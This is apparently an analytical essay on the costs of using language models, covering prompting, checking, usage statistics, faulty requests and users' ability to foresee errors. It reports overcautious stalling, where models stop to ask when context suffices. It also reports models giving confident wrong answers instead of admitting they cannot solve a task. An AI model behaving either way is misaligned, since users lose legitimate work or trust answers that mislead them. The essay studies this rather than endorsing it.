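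Even for discounts, a loss of 0.71 does not show whether GPT-3 failed to identify the task or got the arithmetic wrong. It implies that *uc* is 0.29, which is equally consistent with a model that identifies the task 29% of the time and always gets the sum right, and one that always identifies the task but gets 29% of the sums right. According to the paper, a high loss on easy cases can come from either cause or both. Telling them apart requires separate evidence that the model can do the easy case. GPT-3's 77% on two-digit additions without examples suggests that it had some ability at arithmetic, but calculating a discount is a different task.

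The inference also assumes that people and models find the same cases easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) found that they can differ. People did worst on mathematics and algorithms, with 76% right, and best on questions about images, with 84%. The 18 models averaged 98% on mathematics and algorithms and 83% on images. The two groups answered different sets of questions, so only the order is comparable. Agreement among people also didn't predict which questions models would get right. Models scored 89% on questions that all four human raters had solved and 93% on those that only three had. A model that fails at something a child can do may therefore still have understood the request.

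A model can also fail a test because of demands incidental to the ability being tested. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, took this idea from developmental psychology, where a child may fail a reasoning test because the instructions are too much to keep in mind. They tested language models on four abilities, including analogical reasoning and judging grammar, and found lower scores when the test method was more demanding. The gap was widest for models with fewer parameters and less training text. A model might therefore fail to work out a discount described in a long story, even if it could do the same calculation when given only the numbers.

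Finally, the prompt may lack a necessary fact, in which case the failure isn't due to the model's understanding or competence. Too few discount prompts had this problem for it to explain most of the 0.71, but it makes the email results very hard to interpret.

A more direct test is to keep the task the same and change only the wording of the prompt. Janus rewrote a list-sorting prompt without adding any information about how to sort, and GPT-3 sorted lists far better. The original failures therefore could not have come from a lack of competence alone.

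### How far the result reaches

Several features of the study worked against GPT-3. The volunteers wrote all their prompts before seeing any replies, so they could not rephrase a request after a bad answer, as people normally would. The comparison of times appears to count the whole of *D* against a single case. This is reasonable for someone writing one email but not for someone writing fifty, and it matters most for the email task, where *D* was largest. In the recipe task, people working by hand mostly just named a dish, while GPT-3 often wrote a full recipe (sometimes with ingredients that were not on the list), so the results were not directly comparable. People also rated their own work, perhaps generously.

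Other features of the test also favoured GPT-3. The researchers measured *V* as the time a volunteer took to mark a reply's usefulness on the scale. Someone about to charge a customer the discounted price would presumably check it more carefully. Volunteers also faced no consequences for accepting a wrong answer or sending a tactless email.

Some of the volunteers had experience with language models. The questionnaire asked how much they had, from never having heard of the models to having used them intensively, and the answers varied enough for the researchers to look for correlations. Experience had a weak negative correlation with the loss that volunteers reported, but none with the loss that the research team assigned. The researchers suggest that inexperienced people may be easier to impress. In the published data, however, higher numbers mean more experience, so unless the researchers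 reversed the scale for their analysis, the negative correlation means that more experienced volunteers gave GPT-3 better ratings, not worse ones.

The model, davinci-instruct, was also soon out of date. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), improved instruction-trained models became the default for customers in January 2022. The conference proceedings with the volunteers' results appeared that June, when most new customers would already have used a better model. The questionnaire described an autocompletion system, which may also have led volunteers to write openings for GPT-3 to continue, although this version had been trained to follow instructions.

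With groups of 36 and 34 people, the study could detect large differences like those for discounts, but not small ones. Four tasks are also too few to support a conclusion about generality, and the researchers chose them to cover different kinds of ability, not because people often need them. The study is good evidence that this version of GPT-3 was a poor assistant for some simple tasks when people got one attempt, but much weaker evidence about anything else people might have asked for.

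### Which costs have fallen since

Moreno Casares and colleagues expected the balance to shift as models improved and users got used to them. They published their prompts so that others could try them on later models, and encrypted them to keep them out of training data. Rerunning the prompts would show how much the answers have improved, but the burdens on the user have changed by different amounts.

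The effort of working out how to ask, *D*, has fallen most clearly, because instruction training lets people state a request directly. The exact wording also seems to matter less than researchers thought. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tried 12 prompt templates on seven models and found that much of the variation in scores came from the marking, which often rejected correct answers phrased in unexpected words. The variation shrank substantially when a language model judged the answers by their meaning. That result is more relevant to people using the models, since they also read for meaning.

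Prompt wording can still cause problems. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) reviews studies in which even strong models did much worse with the worst of several equivalent prompts, and it was hard to predict which prompt that would be. Those studies mostly tested models that are now old. In the cost formula, a rare bad prompt adds little to the average unless the resulting mistake is serious, as it may well be in medicine.

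Finding the answer in the output, *U*, rarely takes much effort now that assistants reply to the question and stop. The difficulty has partly returned in another form, because models also produce finished documents. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional tasks, reports that over half of the PDFs GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares until the researchers added formatting instructions.

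Checking has proved much harder to reduce. The same study estimated how much time experts in 44 occupations would save if they had a model attempt a task, reviewed the result and redid the work when it was not good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − *w*) × time by hand

*w* is the share of tasks on which other experts preferred the model's work to a professional's. On average, a task took 404 minutes by hand, and reviewing the model's work took 109. The table shows how many times faster the expert would be with the model than without it.

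| Model | *w* | Counting only the model's time | One attempt, then by hand | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

By this estimate, GPT-4o would have slowed experts down, as GPT-3 slowed down the volunteers. A review takes more than a quarter as long as the task itself, so trying a model once saves time only if the model wins more than about 28% of the time.

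The formula probably underestimates how much time the model saves. Its 109-minute review time comes from graders who had at least two pieces of work to compare, and it assumes that experts start from scratch whenever the model's work is not the better of the two. But graders most often judged GPT-5's losing work to be usable, though not as good. Lijo therefore treats the estimate for GPT-5 as the bottom of a range. At the top, no work needs redoing and the expert is 3.6 times as fast. Even a flawless model could not make the expert more than about 3.7 times as fast if someone spends 109 minutes reviewing each result. Later models win more often than GPT-5 did, so they come closer to this limit.

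Users could check a language model's output less as it improves. In Lijo's mathematical model of checking, finding an error, if there is one, takes five minutes on average, and a worker who knows the error rate chooses how long to look. Each tenfold fall in the error rate saves about 12 minutes of checking. If an error that slips through wastes ten hours, checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than about one draft in 120 contains an error. But to be reasonably confident that the error rate is that low, someone first has to check about 350 drafts and find nothing wrong. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), which also treats checking as a choice, shows that AI help can lower the quality of a worker's output even if the worker acts rationally, because the worker makes the effort while the employer cares about the result.

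Checking a solution can take longer than producing it with a language model. This happened in *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026), where researchers used language models to settle a mathematical question about a well-known learning algorithm. The review took longer mostly because the models' explanations had gaps and ambiguities. Proof checkers such as Lean can do much of this checking in mathematics, but no program can certify that an email to a disappointed customer is tactful.

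Users must also still supply the facts, and the *GDPval* formula leaves out this effort, *W*. Patwardhan and colleagues gave the models detailed requests that experts had already written, usually with the necessary files attached. In their one-attempt estimate, GPT-5 saves 44 minutes per task, so an expert who needs that long to write the request and collect the files saves no time. GPT-5 did worse when they cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data.

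Beginners have the same difficulty. *Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined whether students new to programming struggle to get working code from language models because they lack the technical vocabulary or because they don't realise how much information the model needs. The missing information mattered more. Better checking would not remove the work of supplying it either, because, as *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) points out, even a perfect test of whether an answer is correct doesn't establish what the user wanted. Clarifying questions from the model can reduce this work, and the best agents of 2026 nearly always produce them when instructed to, but the user still has to know the answers and type them in.

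## What ordinary users ask for, and how they phrase it

Moreno Casares and colleagues had to choose the everyday tasks for their 2022 test themselves. Companies that run chatbots have since published records of what hundreds of millions of people ask for, though these records don't show how well the models meet those requests. Other researchers have studied what happens when requests are vague, incomplete or badly written.

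### Requests to ChatGPT

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and sorted one message from each by topic and purpose. A language model did the sorting, and no person read the messages. The model also saw up to ten earlier messages, since a message like "10 more" makes no sense alone. The researchers checked this method against human judgements on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that users had agreed to share. The sample excludes company accounts, logged-out users, users who gave their age as under 18, and users who had refused to let OpenAI train on their messages. Six of the seven authors list OpenAI as an affiliation, and outsiders can't repeat the analysis on the private messages.

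By July 2025, about 700 million people were using ChatGPT each week and sending 18 billion messages, or roughly 26 each. Three topics accounted for about 77% of conversations. Practical guidance (29%) is advice tailored to the user, such as a workout plan or help with homework. Information seeking (24%) covers facts that are the same for everyone, such as the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon. Writing (24%) includes emails, summaries and translations, and in two thirds of these messages users wanted changes to text they had supplied. Programming made up 4.2% of messages and mathematical calculation 3%. The discount task that GPT-3 did so badly in 2022 would count as mathematical calculation.

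Chatterji and colleagues also sorted messages by what the user wanted from the reply. In 49% of messages, users wanted information or advice. In 40%, they wanted ChatGPT to do something, such as rewrite an email. In the remaining 11%, they expressed a feeling or gave a greeting and asked for nothing. Among work-related messages, 56% asked ChatGPT to do something and 35% asked for information or advice.

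The public therefore asks for different things than OpenAI's early customers, who mostly wanted brainstorming and new writing. This affects how easily users can check the results. Someone who asks for a politer version of their own email can judge it by reading it, but someone who asks what to look for in a health plan often doesn't know enough to judge the answer.

The main topics have changed little since then. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports more than a billion users in August 2026, and guidance, writing and information seeking were still the most common uses. The fastest-growing use was making and analysing images and other media, which reached 7.8% of messages after OpenAI released a new image generator in April. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, which runs to September 2026, warns that its figures probably understate business and technical uses, because they exclude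 company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's programming product.

### Requests to other chatbots

Requests differ between chatbots. In March, Anthropic (2026) reported on a week of conversations with its chatbot, Claude. Tasks from computing and mathematical occupations made up 35% of conversations on Claude's website, and personal use made up 42%. Anthropic sorts conversations by occupation rather than topic, so the 35% is not directly comparable with ChatGPT's 4.2%, but the sorting alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Chatterji and colleagues noticed a similar gap in earlier data and attributed it partly to the two chatbots having different kinds of users.

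In a June report, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations by what Claude produced. Explanations were the most common at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under half at weekends, and requests for recipes were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average. A benchmark built from a random sample of real requests would therefore give different results depending on the chatbot, and even the day, it was sampled from.

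Researchers outside the AI companies can only study conversations that users have volunteered. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) sorted requests from WildChat and a similar collection using the categories from the ChatGPT study. Most of the ten largest categories involved writing, and programming was the only one that clearly didn't.

### Whether three topics are few or many

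The 77% figure doesn't show whether people use ChatGPT for only a few things or for most of what anyone could want from a text program, because it depends on how broadly guidance, information and writing are defined. Chatterji and colleagues started with 24 categories and grouped them into seven topics. One of the 24, how-to advice, could include anything from bleeding a radiator to training a puppy.

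The same kind of data looks much more varied when the categories are finer. In a report from January 2026, Anthropic counted over 3,000 work tasks on Claude's website. The ten most common made up 24% of conversations, and the others averaged about one conversation in 4,000 each. Three months later, the ten most common tasks made up only 19%. Anthropic explains that some programming had moved to its other products, while new users were asking more about sports, shopping and home repairs.

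The range of requests is good evidence that people treat chatbots as general-purpose systems. They ask chatbots to revise job applications, for example, which they don't ask of smart speakers. However, people also type questions on every subject into search engines, so a wide range of requests doesn't show that a system can do what people ask of it. People also stop asking for things that a chatbot does badly. If everyone knew that ChatGPT was bad at train timetables, requests for them would disappear from the data. The records therefore leave out tasks that people don't think are worth trying with a chatbot, even though the definition of generality includes them.

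OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users have tried twice as many kinds of task after six months as in their first four weeks. The count includes every kind of task a person has ever tried, so it would rise even for someone whose habits never changed. The doubling therefore doesn't by itself show that people gradually discover how general the system is.

### What repeat use is evidence of

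People who keep using a chatbot presumably believe they benefit from it, since a web search is also free. Chatterji and colleagues grouped users by when they signed up and tracked how many messages each group sent. The first group's total fell somewhat during 2023, but began to grow again in late 2024 and had reached a record by mid-2025. That total includes people who had quit and sent nothing, so the growth can't simply come from dissatisfied users dropping out of an average. The researchers attribute it to better models and to users gradually discovering new uses.

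Repeated use is much weaker evidence of accuracy. The parent whose budget contained the wrong insurance figure would have kept using the model until the bill arrived, and might then have blamed the insurer. People also return to things that are often wrong but take little effort to try, as with the silly songs.

Measures of satisfaction have the same weakness. Chatterji and colleagues had a language model look for signs of pleasure or annoyance in the user's next message. Good reactions were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025. The ratio was above seven for personal conversation but only 2.7 for technical help. ChatGPT may be worse at technical tasks, but users also find out quickly when a program doesn't run, whereas a chat about a friendship contains little that could prove false.

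Few users report a bad answer directly. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied logs from a popular Chinese assistant made by Tencent, where most of the researchers work. The 40,000 conversations included only 65 clicks on the dislike button, but 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones. Some people who repeated a request may just have wanted another version. Even so, trying again is a normal part of using a chatbot, and the volunteers who tested GPT-3 in 2022 could not do it.

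Hong and colleagues also gave 26 models requests from conversations in which users had disliked the original reply. A model trained on real users' reactions judged the new replies and rated 57.1% of those from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the top scorer, as satisfying. Newer models tended to do better, but the correlation between release date and score was only 0.52, and with 16 models in that comparison, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.85. Style partly explains why the correlation wasn't stronger. Users most often disliked answers for being too long, and replies that opened naturally did better than formulaic ones. A model can therefore become more accurate without pleasing people much more, and it can presumably please them more without becoming much more accurate.

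### Practice and fluency

If phrasing still matters, experienced users should get better results. Anthropic found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude. The gap was about 3 points among people who brought the same kind of task, and about 4 after also controlling for the model, the country and the type of use. Users may have learned to get better results, but the gap may also exist because people who got poor results in their first weeks stopped using Claude.

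Many users have to write in a second language. Zhou and colleagues studied which features of non-native English affect language models' answers. They took real requests written in Chinese and had a language model translate each one into English of varying quality, which produced 190,911 variants. One of the weakest begins, "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate". They then gave 5,000 of the variants to 34 open models, which anyone can download and run, and had another model score the answers from 1 to 5.

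The English in each prompt was scored from 1 to 4 on several scales, and the main analysis used four: content (how relevant and detailed the text is), vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics such as spelling and punctuation. For each extra point on one of these scales, answers scored between 0.04 and 0.14 points higher. Answers from a model ten times as large scored about 0.21 points higher. If 0.04 and 0.14 are the smallest and largest of the four increases, improving a prompt by one point on every scale would add between 0.26 and 0.46 points, more than making the model ten times as large.

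This suggests that a clearer request can improve answers as much as a large increase in model scale. But the lowest level of the "content" scale, one of the two with the largest effects, describes vague or off-topic text that any reader would struggle with, so the scale hardly measures fluency. People who compared 100 of the translations with the originals gave them 4.13 out of 5 for keeping the meaning, so some of the variants had lost information. In a second analysis, which compared pairs of requests with similar meanings, better grammar was associated with slightly worse answers. Missing information seems to matter more than clumsy English, as it did for the students new to programming in *Substance Beats Style*.

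The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their answers. They did tend to match the organisation and vocabulary of the prompt, so a person who wants help because their writing is poor may get a less polished text back. Anthropic sees something similar among real users. The reading level of Claude's answers closely follows that of the prompts, although Claude usually writes about one school year above it. (Some of this is appropriate, since people who want an academic paper tend to ask for it in academic language.)

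The study can't show whether larger models cope better with poor English, because its calculation assumes that fluency matters equally at every model size. It also included none of the leading commercial models. And many people can avoid the problem by writing in their own language. According to OpenAI, more than half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly use a language other than English.

### Incomplete and contradictory requests

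In *Beyond Ideal Instruction*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models handle faulty requests. They built 234 tasks in simulated services, such as booking systems and online shops, where a model typically has to use software tools about six times. Each task came with one clear request and six worse versions of it, all written by a language model. An attempt succeeded only if the model took every necessary action in an acceptable order and left the system in the right state. The table shows the average success rate for the 19 models, in three groups.

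| The user's request | 5 proprietary models | 7 large open models | 7 lightweight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is clear and complete | 42.9 | 36.4 | 16.4 |
| Wanders off to other goals | 39.3 | 31.0 | 12.6 |
| Is impatient or hostile | 38.1 | 31.6 | 12.6 |
| Includes irrelevant information | 35.9 | 28.6 | 12.0 |
| Contains contradictory demands | 33.7 | 29.1 | 11.6 |
| Mentions details that don't exist | 31.8 | 26.5 | 11.3 |
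| Leaves out essential information | 23.5 | 17.8 | 7.3 |

Yang and colleagues emphasise that success rates fell by 45.2% for proprietary models and nearly 60% for lightweight models. Both figures apply only to requests with missing information, such as a time, a place or a name, and are relative to the success rate with clear requests. The lightweight averages in the table give a drop of 55.8%, but averaging each model's drop gives 58%, which is probably where "nearly 60%" comes from. Changing goals reduced the proprietary models' success rate by only 8.4%, and contradictions reduced it by 21.5%.

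Relative changes can mislead when the starting point is low. The weakest model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, completed four tasks instead of three when the user was rude, which is an improvement of a third.

When requests left out information, the proprietary models succeeded on 19 fewer tasks in every 100, and the lightweight models on 9 fewer. The lightweight models had the smaller drop because they had fewer successes to lose. The usual summary, that stronger models lose less, is true only relative to how often each group succeeded with complete requests. For someone choosing a model, the success rates themselves are more useful to compare. The proprietary models succeeded more often with incomplete requests (23.5%) than the lightweight models did with complete ones (16.4%).

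A better model can therefore make up for a poor request, but a larger one won't necessarily. The test included two Qwen3.5 models, one with 27 billion parameters and one with 397 billion, though the larger model uses only 17 billion of them for any one token. The larger model scored 33.3% on complete requests, against 30.3% for the smaller one, and 13.7% on incomplete requests, against 16.2%. Each gap is only six or seven tasks, so the two models performed roughly equally despite a nearly fifteenfold difference in size.

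The test also overrepresents faulty requests, because six of its seven versions are faulty. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 label 1,000 real WildChat conversations, it found one of these faults in 22.6%. If requests to the proprietary models had the same mix, with the six faults equally common, the average success rate would be about 41%, compared with 42.9% for perfect requests. If every faulty request were an incomplete one, it would be 38.5%. These estimates are rough because most WildChat conversations don't involve bookings or other tools. On these tasks, the difficulty of the work caused far more failures than the way the user asked.

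### Requests that take several messages

People often explain what they want a bit at a time. According to Anthropic, a typical chat with Claude that ends in a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of messages.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) describes a way to test this, in which a language model plays the user and reveals a complete instruction one piece at a time. For example, the user might first ask for a letter to a landlord, then mention that the boiler is broken, and then add that the letter needs a deadline. The model under test isn't told that more information is coming. The conversation ends when it gives a correct answer or when the user has nothing left to reveal. The test is lenient in one respect, because the model can answer wrongly several times and still succeed. The researchers concluded that models get lost in these conversations.

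If a user's first message leaves out facts, a model that answers it has to guess them, and its later replies build on that guess. The user can avoid this by starting a new chat with all the facts in one message, but by then they have to know what those facts are.

Some users are also better than others at saying what they want. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026) had a language model play both an expert and a non-expert user with the same tasks. On a set of easy airline tasks, GPT-5 achieved 92% of the intermediate goals on average with either user, but made less progress per message with the non-expert. Mistral Nemo, a much weaker model, fell from 87% with the expert to 49% with the non-expert. GPT-4o mini fell only from 70% to 61%, so the ranking of these two small models depended on the type of user. The set contained very few tasks, and on a larger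 set of 37 the type of user made much less difference.

Chong and colleagues also report each model's best result from 8 or 20 attempts. By that measure, experts and non-experts often did equally well, but most people won't repeat a task such as booking a flight that many times.

Much of the evidence on phrasing comes from simulated users, as the table shows.

| Study | Who wrote the requests | How the researchers judged the results |
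|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | ChatGPT users | A model read the user's next message |
| Hong and colleagues | Users of a Chinese assistant | A model trained on users' reactions |
| Zhou and colleagues | Real users, in Chinese; a model translated them | A model scored the answers |
| Yang and colleagues | A model | Automatic checks of actions and outcome |
| *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* | A model revealing parts of a full instruction | An automatic evaluator |
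| Chong and colleagues | A model playing an expert or a non-expert | A model checked each intermediate goal |

Simulations let researchers change one thing at a time, which is almost impossible with real conversations. But a simulated user that holds the full instruction always knows what is missing, whereas real people often leave something out because they don't realise it matters, as patients do with symptoms. They also give up. In a sample of 2,000 complaints to the Chinese assistant, Hong and colleagues found that over 83% of the conversations ended as soon as the user got a poor reply to the complaint.

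### Clarifying questions

A model can remedy an incomplete request by asking about the missing part. The results of Yang and colleagues suggest that if questions recovered everything users had left out, the proprietary models' success rate would rise from 23.5% to 42.9%, but more than half of the tasks would still fail.

Their test didn't measure that gain. A language model had written the users' messages in advance, so there was apparently nobody to answer a question. Yang and colleagues count stopping to ask as a cause of failure and call it overcautious, because they designed the tasks so that a model could work out the missing details from the context. That is reasonable if the user said "the same hotel as last time" and the booking is on file. But if the date is missing and isn't in the system, a model that books a room anyway is worse than one that asks.

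The timing of a model's questions also affects its score. Chong and colleagues describe a task in which the user wants to find an upcoming reminder. GPT-5 asked its questions before doing anything, while Mistral Nemo searched first and asked afterwards. Both ended up making the same progress in the same number of messages, but on a measure that rewards early progress, Mistral Nemo scored 0.88 and GPT-5 scored 0.61. Searching before asking is harmless because a search changes nothing, but acting before asking would be a bad habit when the task is to cancel flights.

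Clarifying questions may annoy people who are already unhappy. Hong and colleagues studied how models reply to a complaint and found that DeepSeek-V3, which did worst, relied on clarifying questions more than any other model. They suggest that people who complain want a correction, not a request for more information. This evidence is weak, because DeepSeek-V3 was also one of the older models tested and may have done badly for other reasons. Even the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, satisfied the judge only 12.8% of the time.

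None of these studies tested a model on the same incomplete requests both with and without questions allowed, so we can't tell from them how much asking helps. But we can estimate when it should. Suppose answering a question takes the user 20 seconds, and reading and correcting a wrong guess takes five minutes. Asking then saves time on average if the model's guess would be wrong more than about 7% of the time. If a wrong guess takes only 30 seconds to deal with, as with a joke for a birthday card, asking saves time only if the guess would be wrong more than two-thirds of the time. A model can also guess and state its assumption, for example that the party is for adults. This takes the user almost no extra time when the guess is right, and makes a wrong guess easier to notice.

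## Whether users can foresee and notice a model's errors

A model that does some tasks well and others badly is useful only if people can tell when to rely on it. They can do this by foreseeing where the model will fail or by noticing that an answer is wrong.

Suppose that someone has 100 tasks that take ten minutes each by hand. A model does each one in a minute and gets 80 of them right, and every wrong answer that slips through takes an hour to fix later. (These figures are invented.)

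| What the user does | Calculation | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Works by hand | 100 × 10 | 1,000 |
| Foresees the 20 failures and does those tasks by hand | 80 × 1 + 20 × 10 | 280 |
| Spends a minute checking each answer and catches every error | 100 × 2 + 20 × 10 | 400 |
| Accepts every answer | 100 × 1 + 20 × 60 | 1,300 |

The model is right 80% of the time in all three rows that use it. It saves users most of the work if they can either foresee or notice its errors, but leaves them worse off if they can do neither.

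People often foresee failures by judging how hard a task is. Someone who has watched an accountant complete a complicated tax return will trust them to add up a restaurant bill. The same reasoning may go wrong with a language model, because the tasks people find hard are not always the ones a model gets wrong. Researchers call this mismatch difficulty discordance.

### The 2024 study of 32 models

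*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) looked for this mismatch in three families of models: ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from BigScience, an open research project. They ranged from the base versions of GPT-3, from 2020, to 2023 models such as GPT-4 and Llama-2. Each model did five sets of tasks.

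| Task | What the model had to do | Items | What made an item hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of up to 100 digits | 3,142 | Carrying more digits |
| Anagrams | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | 1,570 | More letters |
| Geography | Name the largest city within some distance of another | 2,341 | A less well-known city |
| Science | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | 1,544 | People's own ratings |
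| Transformations | Edit or reformat information, such as the agenda of a meeting | 730 | Longer texts and bigger changes |

The researchers gave the models every item in 15 phrasings that a person might naturally use, and collected about 4.2 million answers. A program sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. An avoidant answer could be a refusal, an admission of ignorance or a text that did not answer the question.

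Participants in the first of two human studies judged how hard the items were. The researchers used these judgements to score each item by the percentage of people expected to fail it. The anagram "efe" (fee) scored 18, "ngiotuq" (quoting) scored 50, and a scrambled "acknowledgements" scored 97.

These scores predicted the models' results fairly well, since nearly all the models did worse on items that people expected to be harder. But there was hardly any level of difficulty at which a user could trust the answers. Even at the easiest level, no LLaMA model got 60% of the items right. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor, GPT-3.5, mainly on items of medium or high difficulty, and it still failed some of the easiest anagrams and geography questions. The one clear exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

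A better model can be harder to use safely. Early models failed at sums like 20 + 183, so users had good reason not to rely on them for arithmetic. A later model that can add 50-digit numbers seems as reliable as a calculator, so users have little reason to doubt it when it gets 3913 + 92 wrong.

Phrasing mattered less in the newer models. When the researchers reworded a question, answers from instruction-trained models were more likely to stay in the same category than answers from base models. Some variation remained, though, and certain phrasings worked better on hard questions than on easy ones. A user who tested a phrasing on a hard question could wrongly expect it to be reliable on easy ones.

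### Wrong answers in place of no answer

The models' correct answers increased with scale and further training, but avoidant answers fell so sharply that wrong answers often increased too. In GPT-4, avoidance almost disappeared. To describe this change, Zhou and colleagues used the ratio

incorrect / (avoidant + incorrect)

This measure is the share of a model's failures in which it gave a wrong answer instead of no answer. Three invented models, each given 100 questions, illustrate the measure.

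| Model | Correct | Avoidant | Incorrect | Ratio | Share of attempted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 60 | 20 | 25% | 50% |
| B | 60 | 4 | 36 | 90% | 62.5% |
| C | 90 | 0 | 10 | 100% | 90% |

Model B gives more wrong answers than Model A, but its attempted answers are more likely to be right. Model C has the worst ratio of the three but makes the fewest errors. The ratio describes how a model fails, not how often, so a rising ratio doesn't by itself mean users are worse off.

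Wrong answers did increase, however. Among the base models, larger ones gave more of them. The study also included nine pairs of LLaMA and BLOOM models. Both models in each pair had learned from the same text, but only one had been trained further. The further-trained models avoided questions much less and were wrong much more often. Training on people's preferences probably contributed, because it tends to penalise answers that hedge.

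Much of the avoidance in base models was accidental. A base model might continue a question with more questions, as GPT-3 did when asked about a piece of code. Even this helps users, because they would not mistake it for an answer. When instruction-trained models failed to answer, they more often said they did not know, which is an improvement, but they did so too rarely to make up for the general fall in avoidance.

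The models made more errors on harder questions. With a few weak exceptions, they did not decline these questions more often, whereas a careful person would.

In the second study with people, participants saw the models' outputs and marked each as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. They often accepted wrong answers as correct, and they did not become noticeably more suspicious as the items got harder. They reliably caught errors only in easy additions and in a wider range of anagrams. Both are easy to check. For an anagram, anyone can compare the letters of the proposed word with those in the puzzle. Readers have no similarly easy way to check an answer about the largest city within 98 kilometres of Altea, in Spain.

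### What "less reliable" means

In the 2024 paper, a model is reliable if its errors follow a pattern that people can understand and allow for, so the title does not mean that larger models are right less often. The newer models gave more correct answers and depended less on phrasing, but they also gave more wrong answers, and their successes matched people's sense of difficulty less closely. José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers, told *Nature* that models now answer almost everything, which "means more correct, but also more incorrect", according to Engadget's report on the study.

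The total number of wrong answers also depends on which items the test includes. Few people ask a chatbot to add two 60-digit numbers, and the models would have made fewer errors on a test with fewer such sums. The results for easy items are more relevant to everyday use.

The study left out models that use tools or reason at length before they answer. A model that calls a calculator has no trouble with long additions, and one that checks its spelling should do better at anagrams. In a collection of later examples, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues showed that OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, could unscramble "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". On some very hard tasks, o1-preview and its smaller version reasoned for a minute or two and then gave a wrong answer instead of responding that they could not solve the task. The researchers picked these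 examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples show that it persisted in the first reasoning models but not how common it was.

### Generalising from past answers

People also form expectations from what a model has already got right or wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked participants to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. Participants then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such examples, with questions from 79 tasks in MMLU and BIG-Bench.

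For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, learning whether one was answered correctly didn't change anyone's expectation about the other. This is reasonable, since a right answer about a television sitcom is little evidence of skill at arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change people's expectations, and later used it to estimate what people would expect in other cases. By BERT's estimates, people revise their expectations more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

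Some of people's most reasonable inferences about the models were wrong. For instance, Llama-2 70B correctly worked out where each player ended up after several football players swapped positions. Participants then expected it to solve a nearly identical problem about the same team, but it failed.

Vafa and colleagues use an example to show why a better model can do worse in practice. Model 1 can do only arithmetic. Model 2 can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the easier single-variable calculus. Model 2 is at least as good as Model 1 on every question. But a user who sees that Model 1 is limited will give it only arithmetic, while a user who sees Model 2 solve an advanced problem may give it all three kinds of problem, including the single-variable calculus it can't do.

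With ten questions of each kind, Model 1 gets 10 out of 10 right and Model 2 gets 20 out of 30. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, Model 2's net value is 20 − 10 = 10, the same as Model 1's. If a wrong answer does more harm than that, the user is better off with Model 1, the weaker model.

The researchers then tested whether this happens with real models. They scored how well people's estimated expectations matched each model's results, from 0 to 1. The percentages at the top of the table show how confident a user must be before relying on the model. A user who insists on 99% gives a wrong answer 99 times the weight of a right one.

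| Model | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models tested at 50% and 90%, but worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that people become overconfident about the most capable models when mistakes have serious consequences.

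This evidence is weaker than it seems. At 99%, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the model on the questions it got wrong. For both GPT-4 and Alpaca, people were on average a little over 60% confident that the model would answer those questions correctly, and the two models differ by only one or two percentage points. With 500 sampled pairs of questions per model, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The score is also an average over errors, so it doesn't reflect that GPT-4 makes fewer of them. The example shows that a more capable model can be worse in use, but these figures hardly establish that GPT-4 was worse than Alpaca.

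The participants also saw only one earlier answer and did not know which model they were judging. Regular users of a chatbot have seen hundreds of its answers and may have learned what it is bad at.

### Easy questions in 2026

*Humanity's First Exam*, a test Google researchers published in November 2026, gives more recent evidence on whether any questions are easy enough to trust a model with. It has 544 questions in 136 groups of four. The questions in each group need the same skill and differ only in details such as names, layout or the order of clauses. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

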